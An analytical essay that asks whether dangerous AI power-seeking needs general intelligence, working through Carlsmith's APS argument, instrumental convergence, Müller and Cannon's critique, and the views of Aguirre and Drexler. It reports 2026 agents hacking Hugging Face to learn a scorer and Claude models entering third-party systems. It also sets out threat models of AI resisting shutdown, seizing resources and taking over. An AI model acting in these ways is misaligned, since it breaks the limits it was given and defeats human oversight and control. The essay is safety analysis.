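# Does dangerous AI power-seeking require general intelligence, or only skill at certain tasks?

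## The question and the terms it uses

In AI safety, power-seeking means that an AI system acts to gain or keep things such as money, access to computers or freedom from shutdown, in ways its designers did not intend. Much of the fear that people could lose control of AI comes from the expectation that some systems will do this. People disagree about what would make such a system dangerous. One view is that it would need general intelligence, a breadth of ability like a human's, and some would add consciousness or a wish to dominate. Another is that very high skill at a few tasks would be enough, as long as those tasks bring real influence (hacking, persuasion, strategy, engineering, scientific research) and the system can plan and has some understanding of why power is useful.

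AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go, is one of two real systems that illustrate the dispute. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) says that its play against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 brought new knowledge to a 3,000-year-old game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player. *Google's AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity's Best Players* (Morris, 2017) reported that it was then retired from the game. AlphaGo never did anything to stop an engineer from switching it off.

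The other system is a hacking agent, a language model that is given tools and a goal and left to act over many steps. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, about 700 such agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, even though they recognised that this was beyond their task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real third-party systems without permission.

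The hacking agents differed from AlphaGo in what they could reason about and act on. They could reason about the scorer, about one another and about a company's servers, and they had tools that reached those servers. AlphaGo's model of the world covered only the Go board, so it could not consider an engineer or a power switch. Neither skill nor planning separates AlphaGo from the agents. It was better at Go than any human being, and Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts it among the systems that make and carry out plans on the basis of a model of the world.

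The comparison is suggestive but cannot settle the dispute, because the agents also differ from AlphaGo in breadth, and that may explain the contrast. They run on language models, which are trained on text about nearly everything and can attempt almost any task described in words.

### Motive, awareness and ability

The problem can be split into questions of motive (why a system would seek power at all), awareness (whether it could see that power would be useful) and ability (whether it would succeed if it tried). People who seem to disagree about dangerous AI are often answering different questions.

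A disagreement about chess is a good example. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its makers designed it very carefully, because it can't play chess while it is off. He said it would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, replies that this is impossible by definition. It argues that a chess program searches a space of moves defined by its programmers and that its goal has no meaning outside that space, so the search never includes being unplugged as an outcome to prevent.

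The post then considers a program whose search space extends beyond the game. Its author objects that bringing this in begs the question, but he grants that such a program could well find the tactics Omohundro had in mind. For example, it would be unsurprising if an armed drone that had been taught chess shot its opponent. Omohundro had in mind systems that act in the world and have at least some ability to model the effects. Both writers accept that a harmless goal can give a system a reason to take harmful steps once it can consider them. Omohundro's argument is about motive and more or less assumes awareness, while the Utrecht objection is that chess programs lack the relevant kind of awareness.

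People usually bring general intelligence into the debate to explain what an AI would be able to do. If two agents in a shared environment have conflicting goals and very different levels of general intelligence, the more intelligent one will typically succeed, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). General intelligence can also help explain what an AI would notice. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to recognise more often which intermediate steps would serve its goals.

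Some explanations of why an AI might seek power appeal to consciousness or desire. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* rejects the idea that intelligent machines will inevitably develop a drive for self-preservation, because it likens AI too closely to evolved creatures. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) suspects that the popular fear of conscious machines rests on an intuition that conscious beings, unlike unconscious ones, are free and beyond our control. He thinks this intuition is probably misguided. He uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system.

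### Intelligence, general and narrow

The best-known definition of general intelligence comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which equates it with how well an agent can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this definition with others, including Pei Wang's, which emphasizes adaptation by a system with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter's definition is still the usual starting point, and it has the advantage of being exact.

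In that form, an agent π sends actions to an environment μ, and the environment sends back observations together with a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

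K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no algorithm computes K for every environment.

The formula gives a very low score to a specialist such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue does extremely well in one environment, which has a small weight, and badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions brought reward and picks the one that looks best nine times in ten. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless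 until its engineers modified it.

A machine that could break into any computer network on Earth, but do nothing else, would also score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence, because a computer network takes far more bits to describe than a chessboard. Their formula is meant to measure breadth, so the low score is not a flaw, but it doesn't show that the machine is harmless. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) had already observed that machines that do not surpass human intelligence in any way may still perform tasks better than people. He added that people might not understand how a machine had done its work until long after it had finished.

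Three other terms depend on how many domains a system does well in. Narrow AI does well in one domain or a few, as Deep Blue and AlphaGo do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in VanRullen's wording, is on a par with humans in all domains. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition Carlsmith takes from Bostrom's later work. VanRullen thinks the risk to humanity's existence probably begins somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, whether or not the machine is conscious.

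However, people use these terms loosely. Carlsmith complains that those who contrast "AGI" with "narrow AI" easily confuse how well a system can learn new tasks with how well it can perform them. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a child, who learns quickly but can do little yet, and an adult, who can do many things immediately because of experience. They treat intelligence as the speed of learning, and attribute the ability to handle a hard problem immediately to experience. VanRullen thinks recent AI systems still generalise poorly outside their training, and pass so many tests because the training has grown to cover so much. Whether or not that is true of the systems of late 2026, a machine could perform a vast range of tasks despite being a mediocre learner, or be able to learn anything but have learned very little so far.

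The statement "only AGI would be dangerous" can be about how well a system performs or about how well it learns. A list of what a system can do today is good evidence about the danger if the statement is about performance, but could be badly misleading if it is about learning, since a fast learner might acquire a missing skill after being tested. From here on, general intelligence means the ability both to learn and to perform well across a very wide range of tasks and environments.

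### Power, and reasons to seek it

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, for example, is useful to both a baker and a smuggler. What counts as power depends on the environment. On a Go board, a position that keeps many good moves open is a kind of power, and AlphaGo was very good at obtaining it. The worry about AI power-seeking is about power in the environment where people live.

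An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, and a final goal is one it pursues for itself. In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, the Future of Life Institute gives the example of a runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon and whose instrumental goal is to buy new trainers.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same instrumental goals useful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom generalized this into the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of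 situations.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom thought the word was unfortunate because it suggests an inner urge that a system has to resist. He gives the example of filing a tax return. People in modern societies have no drive to file one, but doing so is a convergent goal because it avoids trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

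The same holds for a machine with an ordinary job. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, imagine a system that runs a company's supply chain. It might line up backup suppliers, prefer to keep its own computing resources and resist shutdown at critical periods, all of which would be good supply-chain management. The goal doesn't have to be ambitious either. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips and could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to check and recheck its count, provided that it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. He adds that an agent may not find gathering resources worth the effort if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces rivals of similar strength, and that a software agent that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy.

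The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Bostrom's example is an artificial mind, however intelligent, whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is not quite the same as breadth in Legg and Hutter's sense. He allows exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals. The thesis is about what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build. Its role in the argument is to counter the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become benevolent just by being intelligent.

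### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never comes without it, and sufficient if the result always comes with it. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, because oxygen can be present without a fire. Winning the lottery jackpot is sufficient for being rich but not necessary, because people can become rich in other ways.

One clear example of a system without general intelligence that sought power and got a dangerous amount of it would refute the claim that general intelligence is necessary for dangerous power-seeking. The claim that a few skills are sufficient has a different weakness, since a skilled system that never seeks power would count against it. AlphaGo is not such a counterexample, because mastery of Go brings hardly any influence and because the serious versions of the claim require more than skill. Carlsmith's version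 also requires planning and strategic awareness. Even so, he describes his conditions as erring towards the necessary, since some systems that met them might not be very threatening. He has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

Dangerous power-seeking might be possible without general intelligence in principle but hardly ever happen without it in practice. To work out that a scoring program or an off-switch affects its task, a system has to know a fair amount about computers and people. If the only workable way to give it that knowledge is to train it on nearly everything, that awareness will come with broad ability, and "narrow skill is enough" will be true only of machines that nobody builds. The claim has much more practical importance if a system needs to know only about its immediate surroundings, such as the company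 network, and can lack most of human knowledge.

Conceptual argument can help to show which combinations of skill, breadth and awareness are possible, and mathematics can show when seeking power would be advantageous. Evidence about real systems comes from benchmark statistics, experiments with game-playing programs and language-model agents, and the break-ins of 2026. Claims about systems that do not exist yet rest mostly on expert judgement, some of which is now part of official danger thresholds.

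## The argument that skill at a few tasks is enough

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith tried to describe the kind of AI system whose attempts to gain power people should treat as a possible threat to all of humanity, without requiring that it have general intelligence. He calls these APS systems because they have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and he argues in six steps from the possibility of building them to a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) treats this argument as a leading formulation of the worry, but argues that the main defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version of it strong enough to support Carlsmith's argument.

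### Skill, planning and awareness

Carlsmith says a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done extremely well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. The system doesn't have to be good at all of these, or at anything else. It can also be a collection of smaller systems that together more or less fully automate the tasks. He admits that the standard is imprecise, partly because the tasks that bring power change with technology and society.

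He writes that this condition "does not, I think, require meeting various stronger conditions", such as human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI. He argues that specialists can do great harm. A system that was very good at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. One skilled in science could design a new virus, and a skilled manipulator could swing an election.

Carlsmith qualifies this in his footnotes. The precise threshold he prefers is a broad one, the level of automation at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise before then. Because his own threshold is closer to "necessary" than to "sufficient", he is arguing only that AGI is not required. That is a weaker claim than that any AI that can plan and has superhuman hacking skill would be dangerous. His conditions aren't strictly necessary,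 since he allows that systems that don't meet them might also seek power.

Bostrom had drawn up a similar list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter, he named six "cognitive superpowers" that might be especially important to an AI that wanted to control the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking, for instance, would let it steal hardware and money or escape human control, and technology research could give it weapons or surveillance. Bostrom defined the superpowers relative to other agents nearby, so how strong a skill has to be depends on how capable those agents are.

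He also thought that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to gain others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research might give itself social skills. In a discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader added that a superb manipulator could persuade human researchers to do the work, and that a hacker could steal the money to pay for it. If so, a narrow system might not stay narrow for long. But this is awkward support for the claim that a few skills are enough, because an AI that broadened itself before taking control would have general intelligence by the time it became most dangerous. Carlsmith's conditions don't require an AI to broaden itself in this way.

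Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then goes. The person uses a model of which actions lead to which results to choose actions whose results score well by some criterion. A machine counts as an agentic planner if assuming that it does this predicts its behaviour accurately, even if its internal workings are different. Its goals can be short-term, and it need not have any between tasks. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because nothing in it resembles using a model to choose among outcomes.

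A planner has strategic awareness if its model can predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the planner could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that model to plan, so knowledge that doesn't affect its choices isn't enough.

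### Which systems meet the conditions

The table applies these conditions to five kinds of system.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No: Go brings hardly any influence | Yes | No: its model covers only the board | Capability that brings power, and awareness |
| Protein-folding model | In part: it does one step of biological research, not the whole job | No: it predicts structures | No | Planning and awareness, and probably capability |
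| Self-driving car | No: driving well brings little power | Yes | No: its model covers routes and traffic | Capability that brings power, and awareness |
| Text generator that only writes plans | Possibly, if its plans beat those of the best strategists | No: it does not choose its output to promote a goal of its own | No: it may have the knowledge, but does not plan with it | Planning and awareness |
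| Hacking agent of 2026 | Possibly: it can break into real companies, but it has to beat the best human hackers | Yes | At least in part | Perhaps nothing |

The verdicts on planning and awareness for AlphaGo, the car and the text generator are Carlsmith's. He was tentative about cars, which he had not investigated, and he was writing about the cars of 2021. He doesn't discuss protein folding, but he lists classifying proteins among the tasks that seem to need neither planning nor awareness. The entry for the hacking agent applies his definitions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Their reasoning about the scorer and the servers clearly shows some awareness, but it is less clear whether they were thinking more broadly about power over people.

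None of these verdicts depends on breadth of knowledge. The text generator covers far more subjects than AlphaGo or the car, yet it still fails. A programmer can easily turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and a loop that carries out each plan, reports the result and prompts it for the next step. This adds hardly any knowledge or skill, but the combined system may now meet the planning condition. So a test of the model alone could fail to show whether the system built around it meets that condition.

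The hacking agent comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but it runs on a language model with very broad knowledge, so it is weak evidence that narrow systems can meet them. No narrow system in the table meets them all. Carlsmith's view implies that such a system could exist, but his examples of dangerous specialists are hypothetical.

### Six premises and their probabilities

A system can meet the conditions without seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms when it should also supply town B. This behaviour is misaligned and may do a lot of harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from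 it.

He links the two with a version of instrumental convergence. If an APS system uses its planning and awareness to pursue a flawed objective, he expects that by default it will also seek power in unintended ways in some situations, because power helps with nearly any objective and the system can notice this. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a grid controller that understood how useful extra computers would be but never considered plans to seize them. He thinks this would be delicate to achieve, but he also thinks this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

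The argument covers the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier premises are true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of those numbers.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
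| Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises exactly. In a May 2022 note, he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the individual premises.

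These numbers are one person's judgement. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The numbers are useful for showing where he has doubts. For example, most of his 20% doubt about incentives comes from the possibility that planning and awareness will turn out not to be very useful, and that collections of specialised tools will do most tasks instead. Causing $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is also far short of ending human control. He gives AI systems that have done that much harm only a 40% chance of going on to end it.

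If the first premise required general intelligence, fewer possible systems would qualify, so the probability that anyone can build one by 2070 would fall or stay the same. Some later premises may become more likely. A system that could learn to do anything would have a better chance of getting from a trillion-dollar disaster to complete control. It might also be harder to make safe, since Carlsmith suggests keeping a system specialised as one way to limit what it can do.

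Suppose, purely for illustration, that a stricter definition of APS systems, one that requires general intelligence, lowers the probability of the first premise from 65% to 40% and raises that of the premise about humanity losing power from 40% to 65%. The product is still 5.1%, because the two figures have changed places. Any catastrophe caused by a generally intelligent APS system is also a catastrophe caused by an APS system, so the total under the stricter definition can't be higher than the total under the looser one. The gap between them is the probability of a catastrophe that involves only systems without general intelligence. Giving 5.1% in both cases puts that probability at zero, so someone who believes that a few skills are enough has to give a lower total under the stricter definition. Carlsmith never estimates the gap, so his 5% does not show how much of the risk he thinks would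 come from systems without general intelligence.

### When seeking power would be worth it

Carlsmith later decided that he had left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI that has some reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (February 2025), he grouped the prerequisites for power-seeking under agency, motivation and incentive. The 2025 essay describes an AI that seeks power in problematic and unintended ways as "going rogue".

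The agency prerequisites are a more detailed version of planning and awareness. Planning has to drive the system's behaviour, since a language model may be able to plan without its output being the result of a plan. The system has to stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to consider going rogue, whereas someone going out for coffee doesn't normally consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it.

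The motivation prerequisites are that the AI cares at least a little about how its actions affect the world, and that it does so over a long enough period. Extra computing power might help with a coding task, but if the task is due in ten minutes, the AI may not have time to steal any and use it. Carlsmith thinks many of the jobs people want AI to do are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful, though growing a company over five years is not. He also thinks the AI agents of early 2025 already met many of the agency and motivation prerequisites.

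He spends most of the essay on incentives, which he illustrates with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she gets $10 million but has to live on the run. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

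As a simple formula, she steals if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is how much she values the prize, I is how much she dislikes what she must do to get it, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on as normal. Suppose A is 6, I is 1, F is 5 and S is 2. With an even chance of success, the left side is 0, so she stays honest. At a 99% chance, it rises to 4.9 and she steals. If she had stronger scruples, with I at 4, the left side would be about 1.9 even at 99%, and she would stay honest.

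The same formula explains why Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI risk rely so heavily on an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, p is close to 1 and the AI has little reason to fear failure. If there are many ways to take over, the AI can probably find one it doesn't mind. For instance, an AI with a rule against lying might find a way of misleading people that it doesn't consider lying. The condition then reduces to A > S, so the AI only has to prefer, even slightly, a world it controls to its best alternative. This is how Bostrom could imagine an agent with a trivial goal, such as making a few paperclips, taking over the world to check its work. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith calls an example of this kind silly but instructive about how easy Bostrom imagined a takeover would be.

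When a takeover is harder, ordinary preferences can easily outweigh the reasons to attempt it. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about making one paperclip and about spending the next week with their family. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but they would have to leave home for a month-long campaign of hacking and construction. They would probably stay home, even though this would leave them slightly less sure about the paperclip.

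General intelligence is not among the revised prerequisites either, but breadth seems to matter more here than it did in 2021, because the range of things an AI can do affects both how easily it can take over and how many ways it has of doing so. A superhuman hacker that was mediocre at everything else might have many ways into a company's network, but far fewer ways to keep power stations running, win over an army or stop people from unplugging the machines it had captured. For such a system, p might be close to 1 if its goal were to get extra computing power or read some private files, and close to 0 if its goal were to take over the world. The revised framework therefore better supports the idea that a few skills are enough for limited power-seeking than the idea that they are enough for a takeover by a single system.

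Several AI systems together might manage what one could not. Carlsmith regards a single all-powerful AI as the extreme case of a wider problem, in which people keep control only because their restrictions on AI systems hold or because the systems don't choose to seek power. Different AIs could go rogue together, or separately at about the same time. Specialized AIs might cover one another's weaknesses if they were able and willing to work together. But Carlsmith's 2025 essay is mostly about superintelligent agents, so it doesn't examine what a team of specialists could achieve.

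### Does awareness bring breadth back in?

One objection is that strategic awareness amounts to general intelligence. A system has to know something about banks, laws, computers and human behaviour to see what it would gain from money, secrecy or staying switched on. Carlsmith's definition requires a model that is "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent such things. If such breadth is necessary, a dangerous specialist may be impossible, or at least far less narrow than the word "specialist" suggests.

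The objection is stronger because companies train language models on huge collections of text, which Carlsmith himself says seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation. He also gives reasons to expect broad systems whether or not breadth is necessary. One assistant that handles email, scheduling and travel is easier to coordinate than three separate ones, and the cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to build one system that learns new tasks quickly.

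One reply is that knowing about many things is different from being able to do them, and general intelligence requires both. A burglar has to understand alarms, insurance, police patrols and when people go on holiday, but he doesn't have to be able to run a police force. Similarly, a system could have a decent general picture of the world and superhuman skill at hacking, and still be bad at chemistry, running a business and learning anything new. This reply seems right, but it shows only that awareness doesn't logically require general intelligence, not that engineers can produce one without the other.

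Awareness also comes in degrees, as Carlsmith says. An agent inside a company's network can see the point of taking an administrator's password if it knows what administrators can do there, even if it has no theory of politics. A system needs more awareness to seek more power, so the objection is strongest against the most extreme scenarios. To permanently disempower humanity through its own plan, an AI would have to understand a great deal about how people would fight back.

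The skill and the awareness might also be in different parts of a larger system. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several separate programs. One generates plans, another predicts what they will earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the programs has the goal of running the company, but together they plan strategically. This is a good answer to the claim that one mind must have all the necessary abilities, but a weaker answer to the claim that those abilities must be broad, because Carlsmith accepts that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up acting like a fairly general agent.

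People have often been wrong about what a task requires of AI, which should make both sides cautious. Carlsmith notes that people might have expected automated driving to need a lot of big-picture understanding, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it. It may be just as wrong to assume that a machine needs a human-like grasp of the world to gain a useful kind of power. But machines may also become superb at hacking or research without any strategic awareness, and then skill at those tasks would be less dangerous than his argument suggests.

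At least one later version of the argument also brings in breadth. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi 2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes dangerous systems as having long-term goals and complex plans, excellent situational awareness, and highly advanced capabilities. This is close to Carlsmith's list. But the article explains why companies will build such capabilities by pointing to the industry's aim of building AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, including the work of teachers, therapists, scientists and managers. That is a forecast about what companies will build, and it doesn't show that narrower systems would be safe.

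The objection does show that "skill at a few tasks is enough" is a misleading summary of Carlsmith's position. His argument requires an AI to have a few superhuman skills and a good practical understanding of the setting in which those skills bring power. For the largest dangers, that setting is most of human society.

### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

Another objection starts from the classic argument, which Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct from two premises in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI could end humanity.

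Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control refers to general intelligence, of the human kind but much greater. The orthogonality thesis refers to instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal without questioning the goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid even if both premises are true.

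Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a machine far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo already has superhuman instrumental intelligence at Go, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to be able to consider the situation outside the game, an ability they regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with an army general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

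They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++. For the classic argument to work, the program must be able to think that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But it must be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider this line arbitrary. They ask why a program that can work out what is relevant to its goal wouldn't also see that reflecting on the goal itself is relevant.

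Carlsmith's version avoids the charge of invalidity because all of his premises up to the loss of human power are about APS systems or what they do, and he defines those systems the same way each time. These premises include neither superintelligence nor the orthogonality thesis. He doesn't need to claim that any level of intelligence could go with any goal, only that some of the systems people actually use have harmful goals and act on them.

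The worry about reflection still applies to him, though, because strategic awareness is very close to what Müller and Cannon mean by looking beyond the board. A system that understood people well enough to predict when they would switch it off would also understand a good deal of morality, since moral disapproval is one reason people switch things off. It might then come to see its own goal as bad.

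The best reply is probably that predicting what will happen, as in "I can't win if someone turns me off", is different from judging what to aim for, as in "Some things are more important than winning". A planner needs accurate predictions to succeed, including predictions about other people's moral judgements, but it can make them without sharing those judgements, just as a good con artist can understand honesty very well without valuing it. This makes the line between the two sorts of thought less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest.

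They anticipate a similar reply, which they discuss as moral insight without moral motivation. They point out that philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Kant thought that greater rationality improves motivation as well as insight, while Hume denied it. They say that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it, and that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Making the thesis unnecessary doesn't weaken Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't use it. As for the need to argue for the possibility, their own evidence is that humans *sometimes* reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that such revision is possible, but Carlsmith's argument fails only if nearly all dangerous systems would revise their goals reliably and in a direction that suited people.

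Reflection could still affect his probabilities. If systems with a broader understanding were more likely to notice and correct harmful goals, the premises about unintended power-seeking would be less likely to hold for general systems than for specialised ones. A specialised system might be aware enough to see that an administrator's password is useful, but not that taking it is wrong. Such a system might have worse motives than a more general one, though it would also be less able to act on them.

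Müller and Cannon conclude that highly capable instrumental AI, even without general intelligence, could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. But they deny that anyone has shown how such a system could threaten the existence of humanity while remaining unable to question its goals.

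## Arguments that agency, generality or access matters more

Carlsmith's conditions start with skill and add planning and awareness. Several other writers agree that a machine with a few superhuman skills could do great harm, but they think the danger depends more on other factors. The main ones they propose are the breadth of its abilities, whether it pursues goals, who directs it, and what it has access to. These views lead to different policies. For example, a superhuman hacking program that only answered questions would be fairly safe if the danger depends on whether a system pursues goals, but it could require urgent action if the danger depends on who directs it.

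### Generality in combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger is most acute when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if people could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system has to do this across a broad range. His "intelligence" is therefore close to skill, and what this report calls general intelligence is roughly his intelligence and generality combined.

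Most well-known systems have only one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is intelligent but not general. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, is general, but he counts it as neither autonomous nor intelligent.

He argues against generality mainly because it makes a system harder to predict. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it won't do anything except play chess. People may also fail to foresee what kinds of things a general system will do, because learning to predict text well requires many other abilities, some of which its developers did not expect. If the system is also autonomous, it can use those abilities before anyone notices them.

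*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should build strong but limited AI tools. Its examples of the least worrying systems are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and AlphaGo. Each is strong in at most one respect, or is narrow and easy to control. It says systems that are strong in two respects are more useful but riskier, and would take major effort to manage. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, but he thinks this danger is different from that of a pet tiger.

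His proposed rules depend on how many of the properties a system has. Developers of a system with two would have to register it before training. Before using it, they would need independent audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an agreed limit. For a system with all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the developer would have to guarantee, among other things, an off-switch that nobody can remove. The developer would also be liable for any harm, even without having been careless, but could escape this stricter liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. A separate cap on computing power would apply to every system.

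Aguirre's more recent wording emphasizes autonomy more. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, quotes a later paper in which Aguirre predicts that as AI becomes "more intelligent, general, and especially autonomous", it will absorb power instead of granting it. The campaign website, Keep the Future Human, still names all three properties. It calls for a ban on building any system that combines high levels of all three until its developers can guarantee that it is secure.

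The argument from predictability is much less reassuring about hacking than about chess. A program that only breaks into computers has a predictable scope, but that scope includes banks, hospitals and power stations. Aguirre partly accepts this, writing in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. There is a good case for treating hacking, persuasion and weapons engineering similarly. With enough such exceptions, his list would start to resemble Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power.

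He also admits that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, so a strong specialist may be hard to keep narrow. His account is more convincing as a description of the worst danger than as a way to identify safe systems, because breadth matters more for a takeover than for limited power-seeking.

### Systems without goals

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that people could get superintelligent performance without building a superintelligent agent. He described AI developing as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job. A company looking for a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan the tests. Each would deliver its result and stop. Some services would help engineers build better services, so progress could accelerate without any one program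 rewriting itself.

Such a collection could eventually do almost anything, which makes it general in a sense, but Drexler argues that this generality would not belong to an agent with lasting aims. He expected self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful, because services would already do what people wanted from such agents. Any that were built would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent capabilities. Keep the Future Human similarly recommends combining parts that people can monitor, with only the whole being both highly general and highly capable.

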